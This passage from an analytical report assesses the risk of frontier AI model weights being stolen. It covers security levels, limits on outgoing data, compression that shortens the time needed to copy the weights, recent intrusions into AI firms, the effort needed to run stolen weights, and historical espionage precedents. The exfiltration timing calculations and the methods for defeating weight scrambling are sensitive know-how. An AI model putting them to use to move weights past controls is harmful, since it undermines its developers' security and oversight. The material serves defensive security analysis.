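Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before the system lets anyone copy or move the weights. A thief who had stolen one engineer's password would also need to compromise or deceive someone else. RAND includes this kind of approval at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Two-person approval works best when requests are rare. If N+1's researchers made 200 requests a day, their colleagues would probably start approving them without looking, and automated training jobs would need standing permission to copy checkpoints.

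RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted that a model could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. To ease the conflict, RAND proposes letting more people use the weights through restricted software, which would allow a researcher to start an experiment on N+1 but not to download the model. Such tools take time to build, and someone would have to extend them for each new kind of experiment.

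Another control is allowlisting, which lets a machine run only approved programs and so blocks an attacker's own. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic uses allowlisting, which RAND expects only at SL4, the level meant to stop most operations by state hackers. But on research machines, the list has to include programs that run scripts, such as Python, because researchers need them, and an attacker may be able to use these programs to run a new script.

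Device rules guard against thieves who can enter the building. RAND expects a developer to search its premises routinely for unauthorised devices at SL3 and to ban them at SL4. It cites a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. N+1's weights would fit on a portable drive, so an insider who could plug one in could steal them without sending anything over the network.

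Network separation means placing the weights on a network with few or no connections to other systems. For SL5, RAND recommends completely isolating all weights except those in production use. It judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. N+1 is difficult to isolate because staff want to use it. Once programmers can use N+1 from their laptops, the machines that run it are connected to devices that are also used for email, web browsing and video calls. A developer could restrict this connection so that only text passes through it. OpenAI took a step in this direction with its changes for Astra, which stopped a single compromised task from opening a route to the internet.

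RAND's experts also overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them. Someone who controls the rest of the machine therefore cannot read the weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

### How long the copying would take

If an intruder gets past these controls, a limit on outgoing data can still slow the theft enough for someone to notice. The limit has to leave room for normal traffic, so it can be tighter on a system that normally sends out little data.

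Suppose that N has 100 million daily users and each receives 5,000 words a day. At about 6 bytes per word, its servers send out 3 terabytes a day, more than the size of N+1's whole file. N+1 has only 5,000 users, all staff, and each receives 100 times as much text as a customer does, for a total of 15 gigabytes a day. Suppose also that the developer sets each limit at the level of normal traffic, and that a thief can use a tenth of that traffic without raising an alarm.

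- From N's servers, the thief can send 300 gigabytes a day. A 2-terabyte file takes 2,000 ÷ 300 = 6.7 days.
- From the machines that run N+1 for staff, the thief can send 1.5 gigabytes a day. A file of the same size takes 2,000 ÷ 1.5 = 1,333 days, or more than three and a half years.

The internal model looks far better protected, but that assumes nothing leaves the cluster except its answers to staff. Research systems also send checkpoints to storage and to other data centres. If the limit had to allow for one full 14-terabyte checkpoint a day, a thief using a tenth of it could take 1.4 terabytes a day and have the weights in less than a day and a half. A developer therefore needs to keep the two kinds of traffic apart, for example by sending checkpoints over a dedicated link that leads only to its own sites.

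*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data but enforces the limit in its network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. An intruder with enough control over the network might be able to raise such a limit.

Thieves can also shrink the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) points out that developers compress models only about fourfold in practice, because the models must still run quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used to make the original. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6%. Random weights given the same training scored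 no better than guessing, so the compressed file had evidently preserved most of the model's knowledge.

Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression. It would reduce N+1's file to 125 gigabytes:

| | From N's servers | From the machines that run N+1 for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Thief's share of outgoing data | 300 gigabytes a day | 1.5 gigabytes a day |
| Time to send 2 terabytes | 6.7 days | 1,333 days |
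| Time to send 125 gigabytes | 10 hours | 83 days |
| Chance of finishing the smaller transfer unnoticed | Over 99% | 43% |

The last row assumes a 1% chance each day that the developer notices the theft, compounded over the days of copying just as the earlier formula compounded over months. The study calculates the chance of success in the same way. It found that, for a public service modelled loosely on GPT-4, compression could cut the time needed from months to days. In the example, compression raises the chance of a successful transfer from the staff system from almost none to a fair one. The developer could lower the limit or watch more closely. With a 5% daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of success would fall from 43% to about 1%.

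The results for larger models are less clear. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 much less repair training, and at about 1.5 bits per weight it scored 48.5 on MMLU, compared with 34.0 for a leading conventional method and about 70 for the original model. They also found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might withstand 160-fold compression, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than testing the repaired model. Nobody has published such an experiment on a model of N+1's size. A thief who wanted N+1 for its skill at long programming tasks might find that this skill degraded first, and that repairing it took training data they did not have.

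The study assumes that the thief already controls the server and has to disguise the weights as ordinary output. It leaves out hardware security and insiders with physical access. It examines three defences. A developer can make the weights harder to compress, keep altering them so that pieces copied on different days are harder to fit together, or add a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a stolen copy as the developer's. Brown and colleagues considered all three promising and favoured watermarking, which they found effective and reasonably robust while requiring few resources.

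A watermark does not prevent theft, however. It could help the developer prove that a leaked file was N+1 and, if each copy had its own mark, perhaps show which copy had leaked. Both uses require the developer to obtain the stolen weights, which is likely after a public leak but unlikely when an intelligence service keeps the model to itself. A tight limit on outgoing data would do more against a state, provided the state had no one inside the building.

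### What intruders have reached so far

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. The *New York Times* revealed the breach a year later and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Internal messages are still worth stealing because engineers discuss designs in them and sometimes paste in passwords.

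Anthropic had several security lapses in the spring of 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two in March that involved no attack. A misconfigured publishing system made information about Mythos Preview public too early, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic launched its programme for selected partners. They could send requests to the model but did not get its weights.

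Security researchers have since shown that a small team can use AI to break into a frontier AI company. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described a break-in by Hacktron, a small security firm in India. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported that the firm had gained access to OpenAI's private code. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, explained that the break-in was a test under a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for security flaws and report them. The reported access was to code, not weights, but code can still help a thief because it may reveal how the company's systems fit together and where it keeps its models.

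In October, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-hunting programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

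In a case that resembles traditional espionage, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the device could have recorded plans and passwords, but it could not have copied a 2-terabyte file.

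Nobody is known to have reached the weights in any of these cases. This is some evidence, though not strong, that developers protect weights better than they protect messages, code and customer records. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview is not known to have tried to copy it, and researchers in a bug-hunting programme normally have to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw. A state's hackers would continue from there, and could spend months reading messages and code to find a way to the research cluster. These cases also include only the incidents that somebody discovered and made public.

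The cases suggest that N+1's developer should look for weaknesses in its suppliers. Two of the 2026 intrusions, the one that reached Mythos Preview and the one by Cathedral, came through companies that supplied labour or software. A supplier with much weaker security can expose a developer whose own security is excellent, so RAND's SL3 requires suppliers' security to match the developer's.

### Current security ratings

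Faisal reports that Reuters could not independently verify the *Financial Times* report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and that Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. An outside assessor can learn a lot from interviews and published documents, but would struggle to check whether two-person approval works in practice or how many forgotten checkpoints there are. The true level could therefore be higher or lower than the rating.

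Other evidence supports a similar rating. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published some months earlier, also put the leading developers at roughly SL3, with some SL4 measures. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the *Financial Times* that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta reports that she thinks they would benefit from the US government's classified threat assessments and its specialists. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do a lot more and that the law should require them to.

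Anthropic's own account is the best evidence, because the company knows its systems and has little reason to make them sound worse than they are. In August it wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and the company's internal models are now far stronger. The attackers it called out of scope included states that combine several unknown software flaws, which SL3 is not meant to stop. They also included sophisticated insiders, and RAND designed SL3 partly to deal with insiders. Anthropic may be thinking of more capable people than the disgruntled employees RAND mentions, but the exclusion still makes it hard to argue that the company fully meets SL3, whatever RAND's assessors were able to see.

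Whether Anthropic kept an earlier promise is also disputed. Its safety policy had committed it to protecting its strongest models from attackers including corporate espionage teams. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that the company was probably breaking this commitment. Anthropic keeps its weights on computers owned by cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Habryka reasoned that a promise to resist corporate espionage must cover espionage by those companies, and that Anthropic could not resist a team that controlled the machines.

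The answer depends partly on whether a cloud company's employee counts as one of the sophisticated insiders whom the policy excludes. The wording supports either reading, because spies working at a cloud provider would be both a corporate espionage team and insiders. Habryka's practical point is harder to dismiss. Even if the hypothetical developer adopted every control described here, N+1 would be no safer than the data centre that holds it. The most direct remedy is confidential computing, which would prevent a cloud provider's staff from reading the weights on machines they run.

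A single rating for a whole company also hides differences between its systems. The servers that run N might meet SL3 while the research cluster does not, or the reverse if the developer has isolated N+1. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that developers rate internal models separately and protect the riskiest ones to at least SL4. Until developers publish such ratings, outsiders cannot tell whether the most capable models are the best protected.

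## What a thief needs in order to run a stolen unreleased model

An intruder who copied N+1's weights would have a trillion numbers but not the developer's inference stack, the software and hardware that run a trained model. Besides the weights, RAND listed only the architecture and enough computing power as things a thief would need. In practice there are several more, and the thief may have to rebuild some of them without any description of the original.

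### What the weights leave out

| Missing part | What it does | How a thief might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture description | Sets out how the model's calculations fit together | Infer it from the weights and test the guesses |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens and gives each one a number | Find the file, which is small, or use N's if the two models share one |
| Inference code | Loads the weights, does the calculations and handles many requests at once | Adapt open-source software |
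| Code tuned to particular chips | Makes the calculations fast | Start with slow general-purpose code and improve it |
| Prompt format and output reader | Marks where each message begins, and separates answers from requests to use a tool | Experiment, or find the developer's own code |
| Agent tools | Let the model run programs, edit files and keep track of long tasks | Use open-source tools |

A stolen weights file would give the thief clues about the model's architecture. According to replies in an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, such a file normally lists the blocks of numbers inside it, with their sizes and often with informative names. One participant guessed that working out the rest could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contained. As an example,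 the participant cited Google's open model Gemma, which took considerable effort to run properly even though outsiders had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the software.

Open models are the easiest to run because their developers publish the design and usually some working code. N's architecture is secret, so a thief who stole N would face many of the same problems as one who stole N+1. But N has public developer documentation, and anyone with an account can check whether a stolen copy gives similar answers. A thief with N+1 would have no public documentation and nothing to compare the copy with.

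### Copies that run badly

A model with the right weights can still perform poorly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot, on vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. The model should have made more than 1,200 successful tool calls (requests to use another program) but made only 218, mainly because vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply. Without it, the model continued the conversation as plain text.

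Moonshot's engineers helped fix this and two smaller problems. About 1,000 calls then worked, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The model still sometimes called tools that were not available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that vLLM lacked.

Moonshot tested other companies' versions of its models and found widespread differences from its own service. Wrong settings explained many of the early complaints. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* announced a set of public tests to catch such errors and concluded that the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly must also be open.

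Some errors are hard to notice. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks outside efforts to run DeepSeek V4, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. An Nvidia program had the wrong value for one of the model's internal dimensions. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the program ran without crashing but produced invalid text.

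Even a model's developer can have trouble running it well. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Commenters pointed out how hard it is to run a service across three hardware platforms, as Anthropic does.

If a stolen copy of N+1 did badly at long programming tasks, the thief could not easily tell whether the model or the software was at fault. The copy might still be useful, because a model that often fails to call tools could answer difficult chemistry questions or find flaws in a program pasted into the prompt.

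### How many chips N+1 would need

Developers run large models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that AI requires. Together, the chips must normally hold all the weights in their own fast memory, so the model's size sets a minimum number of chips. NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of memory for Rubin, a chip now in full production. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) gives 288 gigabytes for the previous GB300 and 192 for the GB200. The older H200 has 141.

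A running model also needs memory for intermediate results from the text it is processing. The estimates below assume that N+1 uses 100 kilobytes per token, so a task with 200,000 tokens takes 20 gigabytes. The figure varies severalfold between model designs. The table uses the 1-terabyte version of N+1 and ignores other overheads.

| Nvidia chip | Fewest chips that can hold N+1 | Memory left over on eight chips | Long tasks that fit at once on eight chips |
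|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 8 | 128 gigabytes | 6 |
| GB200 | 6 | 536 gigabytes | 26 |
| GB300 or Rubin | 4 | 1,304 gigabytes | 65 |

Real models need more memory than this suggests. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) lists the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, at 1.56 terabytes. Eight B300 chips, the same generation as the GB300, have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, yet vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the model as barely fitting. N+1's file is about two thirds the size of Kimi K3's, so eight of these chips should be enough for a small team.

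Older chips would also work. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, an outside user reports running Kimi K3 on 16 H200s, although only one of the two programs they tried could load the model.

A thief could reduce the requirement by rounding N+1's weights to 4 bits, which would shrink the file to about 500 gigabytes. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, needs at least two eight-chip B300 servers at 8 bits but only one at 4 bits. vLLM (2026) reported that the 4-bit version scored at least as well on two mathematics tests. The thief could rent the server instead of buying it. *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM* describes running this model on a single eight-chip machine in Amazon's cloud.

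### A small team and a public service

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026) gives speeds for Qwen3.8 on SGLang, a competitor to vLLM. Eight B300 chips generated 346 tokens a second for a single user, or about 30 million a day. In a larger installation serving many users at once, the 8-bit version processed 3,532 tokens a second per chip, of which about 390 were output. Each user received 30 tokens a second.

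Suppose N+1 runs at the same speed. A team of 100 experts uses it as heavily as the developer's own staff in the earlier example, with each expert receiving 500,000 words a day. The thief also considers offering a public service as large as N's, with 100 million users who each receive 5,000 words a day. A token is about three quarters of a word.

- The expert team needs 67 million tokens a day, or about 770 a second. That is 770 ÷ 390, or two chips' worth of work.
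- The public service needs 667 billion tokens a day, or about 7.7 million a second. That takes about 20,000 chips, plus more for busy hours.

The team would need at least four chips just to hold the model, so memory would limit it rather than speed. It would also run the model less efficiently than a large installation. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) found that an advanced set-up produced up to five times as much output as a simple one on the same chips. At one-fifth the efficiency, the team would need ten chips. Hidden reasoning could multiply the work again, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of what a public service needs.

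The cost would be modest too. Shan and colleagues calculated that generating a million output tokens with DeepSeek V4 cost $0.156 on GB300 chips. DeepSeek charges about $3.48 for that many tokens, compared with roughly $25 to $30 at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*. The $0.156 figure is for busy, well-tuned chips. The expert team's chips would often be idle, so rent is a better measure of its costs. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $960 a day, or about $350,000 a year.

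A state that wanted N+1 to automate AI research would need more chips. Running 10,000 copies at once, at 30 tokens a second each, would take about 770, not counting the chips needed for experiments.

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. The state could still use an unreleased model internally to speed up its own AI research. A shortage of chips therefore does not prevent the uses that worry governments most.

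### How quickly outsiders run new open models

Open models are the best evidence of how long a thief would need to get the software working, because outside engineers have to make each new design run on their own systems.

| Open model | Software and chips | How outsiders fared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | SGLang on Nvidia | Nearly matched DeepSeek's own efficiency after about four months |
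| Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | vLLM on Nvidia | Worked around the time of release |
| Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | llama.cpp on many kinds of computer | Still did not work in October |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | vLLM and SGLang on Nvidia | Worked on the day of release |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | SGLang on AMD | 1 to 2 tokens a second per user at first, and over 100 times the throughput by day 26 |
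| Kimi K3, July 2026 | vLLM on Nvidia and AMD | Worked on the day of release |

Launch-day support for open models is now routine, and SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists examples up to November 2026. But a thief should not expect to work that fast, because the developers of open models help outside engineers prepare. Moonshot gives companies early access to its models for testing. The vLLM team previewed its work on Kimi K3 a week before the weights came out, and LMSYS thanks engineers from Qwen, Alibaba, Nvidia and AMD for helping to support Qwen3.8.

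Kimi K3 also needed new software. vLLM's maintainers had to add code for a new way of relating each word to earlier ones, redesign how vLLM stores intermediate results, and write a new program to format prompts and read the replies. Qwen3.8 reused the design of an earlier Qwen model and ran with no such changes. A thief could adapt existing software if N+1 resembles an open model, but if it contains several new ideas, the thief would have to work them out without the developer's help.

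Volunteers can take much longer. Contributors to llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs models on ordinary computers, expected support for Qwen3-Next to take months of specialised work, according to Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (2025). Munz (2025) reported in October that llama.cpp still could not run the model. Volunteers had to write new code for a wider range of hardware. The design itself was not the obstacle, since vLLM had announced support on 11 September.

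The AMD case is the closest to a thief's position because the first version barely worked. According to Shan and colleagues, almost all of the later improvement came from replacing slow general-purpose code with code written for AMD's chips. The engineers had the published design and specialists who knew the hardware, so a thief would probably take longer to get a fast copy. A slow copy might be enough at first, since someone looking for flaws in a program could leave N+1 running overnight.

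### Models built for other chips

A developer might design N+1 for chips that the thief cannot buy, such as those a cloud company makes for its own data centres. The thief could not use the code written for those chips but could convert the weights, which are only numbers, to run on other chips. Some number formats make this harder. DeepSeek V4 stores many of its weights in 4 bits, but AMD's software could not use that version on the day of release, so engineers had to run an 8-bit version, which takes more memory.

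Chinese thieves might have to run N+1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, because American export controls limit their access to Nvidia's best ones. The South China Morning Post reported that within hours of DeepSeek V4's release, Huawei announced that its whole Ascend SuperNode range could run the model. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted that support for new models on chips from companies other than Nvidia had typically lagged by months.

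That fast launch followed less visible preparation. *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia*, from the newsletter aiproem, relays a common view in the market that DeepSeek delayed V4 by almost three months so that it would run properly on Huawei's chips. If so, adapting a very large model to an unfamiliar chip can take months even when the model's developer cooperates fully. But DeepSeek was preparing a public service, and a thief with a small team could accept much lower efficiency.

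Running a model is also easier than training one. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek could not complete a single training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, but still used the chips to run models. Weaker chips would therefore be a bigger problem for a thief who had to finish training a stolen checkpoint than for one who had the complete N+1.

### Tying weights to approved hardware

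Developers can also try to make stolen weights useless on any other machine. With confidential computing, a thief who copied only the encrypted file could not run it. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Nvidia is promoting the technology for its newest system. The protection fails if the thief also gets the key or finds an unencrypted copy. Researchers who edit or merge checkpoints may need unencrypted copies, so the research cluster would be harder to protect this way than the servers that run N.

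Another approach changes the model itself. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and Saravanan, 2024) tested two kinds of lock. One stops a model from working properly after someone rounds its weights to fewer bits. If this worked on N+1, the thief would have to run the 2-terabyte version, which needs at least seven Rubin chips instead of four. The other ties the model to features of particular hardware, such as how many clock cycles a calculation takes. In their tests, the locks added little overhead and made the models much less usable on other hardware. The locks were only meant to make theft inconvenient, though. Specialised hardware or major changes to the model could get around them, as the paper accepts, and a state would have the resources to try both.

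Developers could also disguise how a model's weights are arranged in the memory of the chips that run it, as *CloakLM* (2026) proposes. The paper covers models in service and leaves training for future work, so the method would not protect N+1's checkpoints.

*MirageNet* (2026) describes how attackers can undo simpler forms of scrambling. If a developer scrambles only some of the weights, the scrambled ones stand out when the attacker sorts the weights. If the developer scrambles all of them, the attacker may be able to recover them by comparison with a similar public model. That comparison would not help against N+1 unless its developer had started from an open model, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5.

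### How long these obstacles would delay a thief

It is reasonable to expect a long delay, because N+1 may have an unfamiliar design and code written for unusual chips, and the people who understand it work for the developer. Kimi K2's failed tool calls show how much can go wrong even with public documentation. A lack of unwritten know-how can also hold back weapons programmes based on stolen information, as the next section describes.

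But this argument assumes that the thief gets only the weights. Banerjee and participants in the online discussion thought that anyone able to steal the weights could probably take code or other secrets too. The servers that run N+1 need both the weights and the inference code, so an intruder who controls one of these servers will find them together. Code is also much easier to smuggle out. In the earlier example, a thief could send 1.5 gigabytes a day from the machines that run N+1 for staff. If the inference code took up 1 gigabyte, sending it would take less than a day, while sending the full weights would take more than three and a half years.

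AI can help rebuild whatever is still missing. Much of this work is programming that can be tested quickly, because a model with a badly wrong architecture predicts ordinary text poorly. A thief could use a public coding model to write and test many versions, and once N+1 ran at all, it could help improve its own software. Subtle faults, such as slightly wrong settings, would be harder to find this way.

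No published experiment has measured how long a team would need to run a new frontier model from its weights alone, so the following estimates are judgements based on the open-model cases. They cover getting a finished N+1 working well enough for a small team, on chips the thief can obtain.

| Thief | With the weights only | With the weights and inference code |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Months, or never | Weeks, if it can find a capable engineer |
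| AI company | Weeks to a few months | Days to two weeks |
| State that can enlist an AI company | Weeks to two months | Days to two weeks |

Criminals could rent the chips, but few groups have engineers who can rebuild an unfamiliar inference stack. This barrier would largely disappear if somebody leaked the stolen model publicly, because one skilled person could publish working software for everyone else.

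An AI company that stole a model would already have suitable engineers and chips. Its main difficulty might be secrecy, since it would want to tell as few employees as possible that the model was stolen. A state could assign more people to the work, and its hackers could go back for a missing file if they still had access to the developer's network.

The length of the delay matters because the value of a stolen model falls quickly. In the earlier example, a two-month delay cut the value of stealing N+1 from 90 point-months to 40, while a two-week delay would cut it only to about 76. A developer that cannot keep the weights safe can therefore reduce the damage by storing its inference code separately wherever possible, although the servers that run N+1 will always need both the weights and the code.

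## Weapon and aircraft designs stolen before they entered service

No theft of a leading developer's unreleased weights has been confirmed, so the closest precedents are thefts of weapon and aircraft designs. Soviet spies stole secrets of the atomic bomb and the Concorde airliner, and hackers stole secrets of the F-35 fighter, before any of the three was in use. The thieves still had to build what they had stolen, and gaps in their knowledge often delayed them by years.

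### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project was the secret American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Soviet spying on atomic bomb research began before the project did. Britain decided in 1941 to begin research on a bomb, and an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets within days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*.

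The most useful secrets concerned the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it starts a runaway chain reaction. David Greenglass, an army machinist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a sketch and notes in mid-1945, according to Sarah Pruitt on History.com. The United States first tested the design that July.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the laboratory's British team, knew far more. In September 1945 he reported on American production of uranium and plutonium, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. The next month, a detailed plan of the bomb reached Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet programme. By then the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, so the Soviets knew the design worked.

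The Soviet Union still had no plutonium, which barely exists in nature. It had to find uranium, build a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium, and build a chemical plant to separate the two. Its scientists also had to check the stolen figures, which might have contained accidental or deliberate errors. They exploded their first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years after Beria received the plan. It was a close copy of the American one and worked about as well, with a yield of 22 kilotons.

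MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* reports that historians credit the spies with saving the Soviets one to two years, and an article by the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two. Without the spies, the test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951. Only weeks before the explosion, the CIA had called mid-1953 the most probable date. Spying therefore explains at most about half of the CIA's error, and much of the rest must have come from underestimating Soviet science and industry.

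*Klaus Fuchs*, in the London Review of Books, points out that the Soviet effort to build an atomic bomb took no longer than the Western one, which ran from early 1941 to July 1945. The Soviets had a stolen design, but they were working in a country that the war had wrecked.

### Concorde and the Tu-144

In 1965 French authorities caught Sergei Pavlov, head of the Soviet airline Aeroflot's Paris office, with plans of Concorde's landing gear in his briefcase. Concorde's British and French makers had only just begun to build a prototype, so any plans he had already sent home showed an unflown aircraft, with faults that its designers had yet to discover. The French expelled Pavlov, but Christopher Klein writes on History.com that other agents went on stealing documents for years, thousands in all.

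The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, looked so much like Concorde that Western observers called it "Concordski". According to the BBC's *The Tu-144 story* (2017), it first flew in December 1968, before Concorde's first flight in March 1969. It also broke the sound barrier four months before Concorde. The resemblance was partly superficial, because Tupolev's engineers had to develop their own wing, control systems and engines. The early engines were a serious weakness because they needed afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, to keep the aircraft at supersonic speed, while Concorde could cruise without them.

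The Tu-144 carried paying passengers for only seven months, from November 1977 to June 1978. Concorde carried them from 1976 to 2003.

The spies' largest theft came too late to shape the original Tu-144. Belfer Center's *Professor unmasks Russian spy who stole secrets of Concorde* describes an agent, codenamed Ace, who handed over 90,000 pages in the 1970s, including secret designs for Concorde's engines. The Soviets had already built an aircraft around different engines. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much time the thefts saved overall. If the early stolen plans helped the Tu-144 fly before Concorde, the Soviet Union gained prestige but not a useful airliner.

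### The F-35 and the J-35A

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter, shaped and coated to be hard for radar to detect. By 2007, intruders had entered computer systems connected with the programme through flaws in the networks of two or three contractors, according to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*. The aircraft first flew in December 2006 and entered service in 2015.

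*Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009) reports that the intruders copied several terabytes of data. Internet News' *Cyberspies Breach U.S. Fighter Data* (2009) adds that the data concerned the aircraft's design and electronics, but that the most sensitive files were on isolated computers the spies could not reach. In 2013, Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was confident that classified material was well protected, but not that unclassified material was. Even after later leaks, The Conversation's *Hacking the secrets of Australia's Joint Strike Fighter* found it unclear whether the thieves had taken anything classified.

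In a separate operation, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, admitted to a conspiracy in which Chinese military officers hacked American defence contractors. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016) quotes emails in which he boasted that F-35 material would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels". A document published in AFOSI's *Cyber espionage and the Chinese government* shows that he translated the F-35's flight test plan for his contacts. A rival with its own prototype could use such a plan to see what might go wrong.

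Kendall told senators that the thefts reduced adversaries' costs and lead time. Breaking Defense's *Top Official Admits F-35 Stealth Fighter Secrets Stolen* (2013), which reported his testimony, gives no estimate of the years saved, and no official seems to have published one.

The J-35A, the Chinese aircraft that most resembles the F-35, entered service in mid-2025, about 18 years after the first known F-35 intrusions. The F-35 itself took less than 14 years to get from contract to service. This comparison doesn't reliably show how useful the stolen data was, because China may not have been trying to build the J-35A for the whole period. El Español's *China moderniza el caza J-35A tras solo un año en servicio* (2026) reports that China is already giving the aircraft stronger engines, better sensors and more weapons.

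China does not accept that the J-35A is a copy. *China's J-35A stealth fighter arrives in Zhuhai for first-ever static display* (Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, calls it "independently developed". Its resemblance to the F-35 is weak evidence of copying, because the same physics constrains every aircraft designed to avoid radar. Still, Derek Ecklebe, a US Air Force analyst, concluded that it reproduces features of the F-35. *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (Military Times, 2026) reports that he thinks China put hardware ahead of adaptable software and new tactics, which are harder to see from outside. How well the J-35A would perform in combat is unknown.

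### A bomber that the Soviets could take apart

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft. The B-29 was already in service, and the Soviets had working examples they could measure, fly and dismantle.

Stalin ordered an exact copy of the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, and Soviet factories then had to make tens of thousands of parts. Even sheet metal was a problem, because American thicknesses were in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills worked in millimetres. The engines were easier, since Soviet engineers already made some derived from American designs. The copy, called the Tu-4, performed much like the original, and the Soviet Union built more than 800.

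| | First flight of the original | First flight of the later aircraft | Original in service | Later aircraft in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 and Tu-4 | September 1942 | May 1947 | 1944 | 1949 |
| Concorde and Tu-144 | March 1969 | December 1968 | January 1976 | November 1977, with passengers |
| F-35 and J-35A | December 2006 | October 2012, as the J-31 prototype | 2015 | 2025 |

Working from a captured aircraft, the Soviets built a reliable copy, the Tu-4, in about five years, but the design was already old. By the early 1950s, jet fighters could shoot down such bombers in large numbers. The Tu-144, by contrast, flew before Concorde, but its designers had no finished aircraft to learn from.

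### Why copying weapons may have become harder

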